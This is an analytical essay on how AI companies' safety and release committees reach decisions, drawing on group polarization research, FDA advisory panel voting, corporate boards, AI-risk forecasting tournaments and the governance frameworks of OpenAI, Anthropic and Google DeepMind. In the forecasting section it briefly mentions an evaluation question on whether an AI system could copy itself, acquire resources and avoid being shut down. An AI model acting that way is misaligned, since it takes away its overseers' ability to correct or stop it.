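A company's executives could release a model against its release committee's advice even if the committee had a mixed membership and a good moderator, and the safety team had time to prepare. People who put authority and incentives first therefore care less about who sits on a committee than about who can stop a release and what the members stand to gain or lose. Some writers on AI risk argue that a company can act irresponsibly even if every employee is responsible and would have preferred a different decision.

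The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, applies this view to particular companies. It asks OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also asks Google DeepMind to establish clear authority over releases, because the institute could not tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' consent. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, so its override rule may have changed since the index came out.

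These recommendations rest on expert judgment. Seven reviewers chosen by the institute read mostly public evidence about nine companies and graded them, and the institute averaged the grades. The index does not test whether companies make safer decisions when a committee has the final say.

### How a careful committee can approve a bad release

The argument starts with the power to appoint members. Suppose employees' private estimates of the chance that a model will cause serious harm average 10 percent. An executive appoints a committee of five people whose estimates average 4 percent, perhaps only because they seemed easy to work with. The committee's discussion changes nobody's mind, so the group does not polarize, and it recommends release. Five employees picked at random would probably have been more cautious.

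Whoever prepares the meeting can have a similar effect. If the agenda item is which safeguards to attach to a release, the committee may never discuss whether to release the model. In the earlier example with nine arguments, a briefing with all five arguments for release but only one of the four against would start every member at +0.67 instead of +0.11, and discussion might not move them.

A company also controls much of the work that produces the evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Evidence can also be lost unintentionally. At a workshop described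 in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, said that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting accidents. A committee would then see a clean record and have no reason to doubt it.

Money can change a decision even when everyone has complete evidence. Suppose a company is worth 100 units, and releasing a model has a 95 percent chance of earning it 10 and a 5 percent chance of causing damage of 1,000. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected gain from the release is

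0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5

With all of the damage included, the result is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5

The numbers are invented and leave out any benefit to users, but they show how an executive and an outside critic could agree that the risk is 5 percent and still disagree about the release. Employees who own shares face the same imbalance, because a share's value can't fall below zero, although they would also have to live through the disaster.

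A member who thinks a release is wrong must also decide whether to say so. In a simple model, objecting is worthwhile only if

*p* × *B* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that this one objection stops the release, *B* is the value the member places on stopping it, and *c* is the personal cost of objecting, such as losing a job. Suppose all seven members of a committee set *B* at ten times *c*. Each would give up the job if that were certain to stop the release. But if each thinks a lone objection has a 5 percent chance of working, *p* × *B* is only half of *c*, and all seven stay quiet. Together they could probably have stopped it.

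People may keep safety concerns to themselves even when their jobs are not at risk. At the same workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative among the reasons. Dismissals can make everyone who remains more reluctant to speak up. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this account, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

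Competition can loosen a committee's standard while its risk estimate stays the same. Suppose a committee rejects any release that adds more than 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and it thinks its own model would bring that chance to 5 percent. If it expects a rival's model to bring the chance to 4 percent anyway, it may count only the one extra point and approve. If the rival's committee reasons the same way, both companies release models that neither would have released without the other as a rival. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors' actions.

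Some employees sincerely believe that the world is safer if their company leads than if a less careful one does. They could be right at one company, but the employees of rival companies cannot all work for the most careful one.

### Financial ties and votes on drug committees

AI companies rarely publish how the members of a safety committee voted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long recorded the votes of the outside experts who advise it on new drugs. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the FDA appoints these experts, considers their votes, and makes the final decision itself. Their committees resemble a company's advisory group in this respect.

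*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members who had financial ties to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, with members who had no ties. An odds ratio of 1 means that the two groups were equally likely to vote in the sponsor's favor. The last column converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting in the sponsor's favor.

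| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The figure for ties to both sides could easily be due to chance. The usual explanation for the pattern is that a member with several clients gains little from helping one at the expense of another. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, has since put the effect of a sponsor tie at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC, a trade publication. Members who held an ownership stake only in the sponsor also tended to vote more favorably, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016).

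The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Based on the published p-values, the ratio for advisory boards could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15, and the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could be due to chance. An FDA-commissioned study in 2009 found no statistically significant link between ties and votes. A 2006 study found only a "small" link for certain ties, its author told the FDA in testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024). *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

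The records also cannot show that money changed anyone's vote. A drug company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already like its products. But the FDA excludes some people with conflicts of interest before they can vote, which may hide part of the effect. For 17 meetings about opioids, GAO counted 15 recusals among 496 invitations.

Still, employees who review their own company's AI model have the kind of tie that looked worst in these data, because their salary, shares and career all depend on that company. The FDA needed a formal waiver to seat one expert who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. A senior employee at an AI company could easily own more stock than that in their employer.

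An incentive also has a much larger effect when every member shares it than when only one does. Suppose eleven members vote independently, each with an even chance of favoring the sponsor, so the sponsor wins half the time. If one member's chance rises to 60 percent, the sponsor wins about 52 percent of the time, but if all eleven members' chances rise to 60 percent, it wins 75 percent of the time. FDA committees are usually closer to the first case, since only about 13 percent of the people at the median meeting reported a conflict, while an internal committee at an AI company is closer to the second. The 60 percent figure comes from drug experts, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI staff.

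The strongest association in the FDA research concerns members of the public who testify at these meetings but don't vote. Gentilini and colleagues found that speakers with financial ties had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favorable testimony. The Harvard Gazette (2025) describes a study of 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings, and PharmaVoice reports that 43 percent came from speakers who disclosed a conflict. Companies may simply pay the travel costs of patients whom a drug has helped, but the committee still hears more from those patients than from others. If something similar happens in AI companies, rules about who may vote will not be enough, because the staff who present the test results also have a stake in the release.

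Evidence from the same field suggests that advice can matter even without authority. The FDA approved a product despite a negative committee vote only six times in six years, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*. The agency and its advisers may usually agree because they read the same evidence. But the committees meet in public, so the FDA has to explain itself when it overrules them, whereas a company may never have to explain why it overruled a private recommendation.

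### Incentives also decide who is in the room

Defenders of mixed membership can reply that much of this argument is about membership. An executive who appoints only optimists to a committee changes its composition, and a company's composition is also affected when worried employees resign or worried candidates never apply.

Removing incentives also changes membership. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, which set up a task force on the FDA's committees, notes that the qualifications that make experts attractive members often create their ties to drug companies. A rule against all ties could therefore exclude some of the people who know most. Adding outsiders doesn't guarantee independence either. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has paid less attention to members who represent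 the public, even though some belong to groups that drug companies fund.

A committee with real power can still drift during its own discussions. OpenAI has a four-person panel with authority to halt releases, according to Fortune (2025). If its members all began with the same lean, their authority would turn any drift directly into a decision. An executive who can override a committee can also correct its mistakes, including being too lenient.

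The federal judges discussed earlier are the best evidence for this reply. They have life tenure, decide cases rather than advise, and normally have no financial stake in the outcome, yet having one colleague from the other political side changed the majority's votes by 5 to 12 percentage points on average. On drug committees, having a financial tie only to a drug's sponsor is associated with a difference of about 10 points in voting. Courts and drug committees are too different for an exact comparison, but these figures do not support the claim that incentives outweigh membership.

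### A worried committee as the test

A company could begin to separate the two effects by collecting private ratings before and after a meeting and placing the official decision on the same scale. If *m₀* and *m₁* are the average ratings before and after, and *D* is the decision, then

*D* − *m₀* = (*m₁* − *m₀*) + (*D* − *m₁*)

The first term on the right is the change in members' private views, which captures polarization. The second is the gap between what members think afterward and what the group decides, which should capture the effects of fear and outside pressure.

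The table gives invented examples on a scale from −5 (certainly withhold) to +5 (certainly release), for a company where the incentives favor release.

| | *m₀* | *m₁* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable committee, polarization only | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Favorable committee, incentives only | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| Worried committee, polarization only | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Worried committee, incentives only | −2 | −2 | +1 |

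Both favorable committees reach the same decision, so the decision alone can't show whether polarization or incentives caused it. A committee whose members start out worried is a better test, because polarization should make them more worried, while incentives should make the committee's decision more lenient than their private ratings.

A gap between ratings and decisions could have other causes, such as majority rule or a shared norm like the one that made people vote more generously in the experiment by Jachimowicz and Puppe. A stronger test would give similar committees the same evidence and vary only the incentive, for example by paying some members the same amount whether or not the company releases the model. Biased appointments and one-sided briefings need a different check, because they affect *m₀* before anyone meets. The company could compare members' first ratings with those of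 employees it did not appoint and of outsiders who had seen all the evidence.

Members would also have to trust that their ratings were private. If they feared an executive could identify them, they might record the answer the company wanted, and the gap would disappear from the data.

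## Do findings on citizens hold for experts?

Most of the evidence comes from students and ordinary citizens, who knew only part of what they discussed and had little to lose by judging it badly. Members of a safety body usually know more and are accountable for the outcome. Supporters of mixed membership can point to appeals court judges, who are experts and whose votes still shifted with their colleagues'. Defenders of like-minded expertise can reply that specialists know things citizens don't, so their agreement may be well founded. People who put procedure first have tested their procedures mainly on citizens. People who stress incentives care less about what experts know than about who pays them.

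There are good reasons to expect experts to drift less than citizens. They already know many of the arguments, they expect others to check their work, and many of them criticize for a living. One experiment at a research university randomly matched evaluators with grant proposals, producing 2,130 pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, apparently because familiarity made them more critical. They also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which is less reassuring because a release committee often has to judge something new.

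Experts who trained together may share blind spots, so seven of them may provide the equivalent of only two or three independent judgments. They belong to small professions, where an open quarrel can do them more harm than it would do strangers in a one-day experiment. They also defer to whoever knows the most about a subject, as judges did to specialists. Some AI safety researchers have raised similar worries about their own field. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which describes 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024, lists insularity and a lack of independent thought among the mistakes that interviewees mentioned most often. The interviews also showed more disagreement than outsiders might expect, though the interviewer had looked for people with varied opinions.

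### Company directors

Corporate boards resemble a release committee more than most groups in the experiments do. Their members know one another, meet repeatedly and make decisions that cost real money. Zhu's doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, *Group Polarization on Corporate Boards* (2009), used records from 1991 to 2006 to examine major decisions by the boards of Fortune 500 companies, including how large a premium to pay for another company. A buyer that pays $140 for shares trading at $100 pays a premium of 40 percent.

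Nobody had asked the directors for their opinions before the meetings, so Zhu inferred them. Directors often sit on several boards, and Zhu assumed their idea of a reasonable premium came from the acquisitions they had already seen. Zhu used the average of these past premiums to estimate the board's average view before discussion. Suppose premiums are usually about 30 percent and the directors on one board have seen an average of 40 percent. Group polarization predicts that this board will pay more than 40 percent, and that a board with an average of 20 percent will pay less than 20.

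The dissertation found strong evidence that boards polarized as the theory predicts. This held across the decisions it covered, which also included executive pay and diversification into other lines of business. *Group polarization on corporate boards* (Zhu, 2013), a journal article that grew out of the same research, reports the same pattern for acquisition premiums. Directors' experience and accountability evidently did not prevent polarization.

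The weak point is that directors' prior views are inferred from past acquisitions, so a director who opposed an expensive one, or came to regret it, would count as someone who favors high premiums. A company that already plans to spend heavily might also recruit directors who are used to expensive deals, and the seller influences the price too. As with the judges, the records show only decisions, not whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

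### Why more diverse boards went further

In the dissertation, boards polarized more when their directors were demographically diverse, and also when the directors' prior positions were diverse. Both results complicate the case for mixed committees.

A likely reason is that directors in the minority keep quiet. In *Group Polarization in Board Decisions about Strategic Change*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) write that a director who questions a plan most colleagues support may seem to be challenging the group or failing to understand the plan. The board may not nominate that director again, and colleagues may not recommend them to other companies. Zhang and colleagues also cite Westphal and Bednar (2005), who found that directors of struggling companies tended to underestimate how worried their colleagues were. They were then less likely to speak up, so a board could seem unconcerned even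 when its members were worried.

Demographic similarity might reduce this risk. People who resemble their colleagues may feel safer disagreeing with them, and their colleagues may be more willing to listen. Other results in the dissertation fit this explanation, because polarization was weaker when directors in the minority had more relevant experience or more power than those in the majority.

Silence could also explain why diverse positions made things worse. Suppose that a share *p* of the board prefers a premium of *m*, while everyone else prefers *M*. The average view before the meeting is

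*m₀* = (1 − *p*)*M* + *pm*

If the minority says nothing and the board adopts the majority's position, the decision differs from that average by

*M* − *m₀* = *p*(*M* − *m*)

Suppose three directors on a board of five prefer 45 percent, and the board chooses 45. If the other two prefer 40 percent, the average preference is 43, and the decision goes 2 points beyond it. If they prefer 25 percent, the average is 37, and the decision goes 8 points beyond it. The majority's preference is the same in both cases, but the board looks more polarized when the disagreement is wider. This is an illustration, not Zhu's own explanation, and it works only if the minority has no influence.

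Variety of opinion moderated the votes of judges, made no difference to how far mock juries shifted, and increased polarization on boards. The risk of dissenting may partly explain these differences. Judges keep their jobs if they dissent, while directors depend on colleagues for their next appointment. An employee on a release committee is in a position more like a director's, though this is an inference.

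Of the two awkward results, the demographic finding has more support. Zhu repeats it in the 2013 article, but the main results there do not include the diversity of prior positions. The article also reports that expertise in the minority reduced polarization. In both works, Zhu found that boards polarized more when they had more influence over management, which complicates the case for giving committees more authority.

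The Chinese evidence points in nearly the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues studied 2,537 listed companies from 2008 to 2018 (8,172 observations). They measured how much each company reallocated its resources when its performance declined, and inferred directors' prior views from the changes they had experienced in earlier declines. Boards polarized again, but a higher proportion of women reduced the effect, as did greater board power relative to the chief executive.

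Zhang and colleagues suggest that women directors make discussion more thorough and bring in more varied information. Their measure is narrower than Zhu's, since a board can include many women and still be uniform in other ways. The studies also cover different countries and decisions. Together, they make it more believable that experienced boards polarize, but they don't show whether demographic variety on a safety committee would help or hurt.

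### Reviewers who see other reviewers' scores

Researchers can't use records of past decisions to separate the influence of colleagues from everything else that affects a decision. An experiment with real grant applications came closer to isolating that influence. In two funding competitions at a leading research university, 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects competing for more than $250,000. After an evaluator scored a proposal, the experimenters showed them scores from other reviewers and varied whether these were higher or lower than the evaluator's own.

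Lower scores influenced evaluators more than higher ones. Evaluators paid more attention to a proposal's weaknesses than to its strengths. Those who saw neutral or higher scores wrote shorter comments that focused more on matters such as confidence in their own judgment. The researchers concluded that evaluators were more afraid of funding a bad project than of rejecting a good one.

This shift differs from group polarization because it favors one direction, whatever the group's initial lean. Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 8 points and another gives it 4. If the first comes down by one point after seeing the second's score, and the second goes up by only half a point, the average falls from 6 to 5.75. The only new information either reviewer has is the other's score. The arguments in the mock juries were similarly one-sided, but they pushed awards up.

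Whether a release committee drifts toward alarm or complacency may depend on who has to prove their case. If the product team asks for permission to release a model, members who look for weaknesses will look for dangers, which may make the committee too alarmed. If a safety researcher asks for a delay, the same habit may lead members to pick apart the evidence of danger, which may make the committee complacent. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI staff. The grant reviewers also saw scores instead of arguing face to face, so the experiments show how a colleague's verdict can influence reviewers without discussion.

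### Following earlier votes on drug panels

The outside experts who advise the FDA talk before they vote. Until 2007 they voted one at a time, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting because it feared herding, in which people follow earlier votes against their own judgment.

Herding can be sensible for each person and bad for the group. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be right, that each expert's private assessment is right 70 percent of the time, and that experts trust their own assessment whenever the evidence is evenly balanced. The first two vote yes. The third privately thinks the answer is no, but the odds in favor of yes are now

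(7/3)² × (3/7) = 7/3

so the third also votes yes. Everyone after that faces the same calculation and votes yes too, and their private assessments never reach the panel. With eleven members voting in this way, the majority is wrong about 16 percent of the time. If all eleven voted independently, it would be wrong about 8 percent of the time.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change in voting procedure and data on at least 10,000 votes to estimate how often this happened. They estimated that around half of the experts were willing to vote against their private assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only 9 percent of the sequential votes were herd votes. The second figure can be lower because experts who are willing to follow earlier votes don't have to go against their own assessment when those votes agree with it.

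The raw figures fit this estimate. Panels voted unanimously on about 45 percent of questions under the old procedure and 26 percent after the change. The FDA may also have asked its panels harder questions in later years, which is one reason to estimate a model instead of relying on these figures alone. But nobody can observe a private assessment directly, so the 9 percent estimate is reliable only if the model is roughly right.

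Discussion among the same kind of experts also seems to help. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, analyzed transcripts of FDA committee meetings and estimated that deliberation significantly increased the accuracy of decisions. This estimate also depends on a model. The two studies are compatible, since experts can learn from one another during a discussion and still follow one another when they vote.

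Unlike polarization, herding moves a group toward its first voters, who may hold the minority view. If members of a release committee state their positions in turn and the most senior person speaks first, the committee could end up following that person even when most members had privately leaned the other way. This is an inference from drug panels, whose members were outside advisers who did not manage one another.

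### People who disagreed about AI for months

The closest evidence on AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", named for their accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped other people improve theirs.

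Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about other threats. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe of any kind covered by the tournament, the medians were 12 percent and 2.13 percent.

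Neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They find it easier to explain if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can check their predictions for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

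Critics suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. So in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks. On the calls, which usually had a moderator, they had to summarize each other's views.

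Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the human population tiny or very poor for at least a million years.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

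The worried group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The project itself therefore changed minds even less than the table suggests. The skeptics did not clearly shift either way, since their median and mean moved in opposite directions.

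This result differs from what group polarization predicts for like-minded groups, but the two camps met together. They hardly converged, unlike the opposed camps among the 455 undergraduates, perhaps because most of the worried participants had already heard the main objections.

### Why they still disagreed

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides for the best arguments on each side, their answers largely matched, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. Nor did the two camps simply expect different things in the next few years. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 near-term events that might change people's minds, and collected quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would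 be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect a more than 10 percent chance of later raising it above 1 percent, because that chance alone would push their current estimate above 0.1 percent (10% × 1%). Skeptics therefore have to expect most new evidence to change their estimates very little.

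The camps differed about how fast and how completely things could go wrong. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. When the organizers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a severe drop in population or well-being, the median probabilities were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

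This disagreement rested on different views of what counts as good evidence. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Worried participants gave such arguments more weight and started from what happened to other species after humans arrived. A safety committee with both kinds of members could see all the same test results and still disagree, because some members would look for evidence that the harm had already happened, while others would want it ruled out.

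Both camps also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence, though they cannot exclude social pressure. Either way, an expert's opinion about AI risk seems to depend partly on peers outside the committee, over whom its chair has little control.

Scientists who test rival theories together report somewhat more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of those surveyed said their beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they had not and 41 percent said it was complicated. These scientists could test their theories with a study, whereas the AI forecasters were arguing about 2100.

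The 2023 project had only 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed strongly and explained themselves well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the worried participants. Participants gave private estimates instead of making a joint decision, so the results show how stubborn expert opinion can be, but not what the group would have agreed to do about a particular model.

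### What later forecasts add

These estimates predate recent advances in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* checked forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers had become known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

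Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were about as worried about long-term risks as inaccurate ones. A company therefore couldn't use these track records to decide which camp deserved more seats on its committee. It could still gain from combining the forecasters' estimates, since the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

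Since June 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a newer, larger panel of more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. *Introducing LEAP* compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists on AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between professions showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts still disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half the sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, and another quarter expected 10 percent or less.

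A committee with one member from each profession could therefore be as like-minded, or as divided, as a committee of computer scientists. This was observed in forecasts of AI progress, and we can only infer that it applies to judgments of safety. It is still a good reason to ask candidates what they think instead of guessing from their job titles.

Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Events in the world are a likelier cause than persuasion, because panelists answer surveys rather than debate one another. But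 the question was about impact, and the camps of 2022 and 2023 had disagreed most about extinction.

For smaller disasters, however, superforecasters gave a higher chance than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on whether AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70 percent chance, the median expert 62 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent.

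Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which experts a company asks. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and 2 percent if it progressed slowly. The worried experts of 2023 had put the chance of a far worse outcome, extinction or permanent collapse, at 20 percent. The surveys used different questions in different years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a committee of experts recruited from the 2023 group would probably start from a much higher estimate than one recruited from the 2026 panel.

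## What the record of AI companies shows

Researchers can survey AI experts, but no AI company appears to have published what the members of its safety body thought of a model before they discussed it. Group polarization is a shift from members' initial views, so nobody can show that it happened without a record of those views. But companies publish rules about who decides, and they have partly explained several decisions, which is enough to judge which explanations fit better.

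### OpenAI's advisers, executives and board committee

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework divides responsibility for a release among three parties. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges how much risk would remain with safeguards in place, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it and demand reports.

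The executive who receives the group's advice chooses its members, who serve one-year terms that the executive can renew. The executive also appoints the chair, who settles anything the group has to decide. Because the framework doesn't require a vote, a recommendation could hide a narrow split or a disagreement between the chair and everyone else. Executives can decide without the group's advice, so members can't delay a release by withholding it.

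OpenAI wants the group to provide "a diversity of perspectives" but has no rule about how its members should differ. It reserves no seat for an outsider, a particular profession, or someone with a different view of AI risk.

Two of the company's instructions could push the group's discussions in opposite directions. The framework tells members to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so anyone who wants a long delay has to justify it. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says the company has treated some models as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out, which leaves members who think a model is safe to prove it. Nobody outside the company knows which instruction influences meetings more.

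OpenAI wrote the 2026 framework to comply with Californian and European law, and it leaves the three-part structure in place. The 2026 framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The 2026 framework also commits the company to writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The company may consult outside experts but doesn't have to.

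OpenAI's internal files may not show whether the group polarizes either. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. But neither framework calls for members to record their own estimates before they meet, so the files could contain a careful account of the group's conclusion but no record of its members' initial views.

OpenAI has since proposed a different decision rule for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured evidence about risk before any major run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed process. One employee looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes an "objection report", which the training team has to answer. The head of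 safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the argument, and each can veto the run.

Any of the three reviewers, all senior OpenAI staff, can veto a run, so the most cautious one decides. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of objecting to a typical run. The chance of a veto is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, if they judge independently, but only 10 percent if they always agree. Like-minded reviewers would therefore make the rule much weaker than it looks. OpenAI was still introducing the rule when it published the guidelines.

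OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, added that the company reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI had also planned an advisory council of cybersecurity practitioners. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described the council as a way to bring experienced defenders into close contact with the company's teams.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

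Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, two executives whose names are public, the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to seek comments from inside and outside the company, and to share any decision to go ahead with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its directors, which partly answers the worry that everyone with power gains from a release. But the 2025 policy did not give the trustees a vote on individual models.

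Google DeepMind described its arrangements less precisely. In its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, it left approval of safety plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three councils as examples. Two months later, it wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that its co-founder Shane Legg led one of them, the AGI Safety Council, and that Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chaired another, the Responsibility and Safety Council.

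| Body | Role in a release | Are the members' names public? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Not in either framework |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can review the decision | Yes |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decided, under the 2025 policy | Yes |
| Anthropic's board and trust | Received the decision first, under the 2025 policy | Yes |
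| Google DeepMind's councils | Approved safety plans, under the 2025 framework | Leaders of two councils |

Companies tend to name the people who oversee a decision but not the experts who prepare it. Outsiders can therefore estimate a board member's prior view of AI risk from their published writing, but they cannot do this for an unnamed adviser whose recommendation may determine what the board member sees.

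*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that three developers intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The companies have since set up more formal reviews, but executives still make most of the decisions.

### An appointment meant to bring disagreement

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The foundation praised his technical and government experience. It also described him as someone who takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

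This is close to the argument for mixed membership. Outsiders usually learn only what job an appointee has held, but here they also learn something about a view Christiano already held. Whether his appointment made the committee more mixed depends on what the other members think. He could supply arguments they lacked if they were confident about OpenAI's safeguards, but he would reinforce their existing concern if they were already worried.

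Christiano also comes from the same field as the people whose work he reviews, so he may share some of their assumptions. He worked at OpenAI and founded the center in which METR began as a team, and METR is now one of the company's outside assessors.

Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models. Because of the appointment, he agreed to stay out of all the center's model evaluations, as well as anything to do with OpenAI. Adding him to one reviewing body therefore deprived another of much of his judgment.

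The appointment also does not remove the committee's incentives. The foundation owns a large stake in the company, so a costly delay reduces the value of its assets. But it is also a charity whose mission could justify accepting the loss.

### A disputed reorganization

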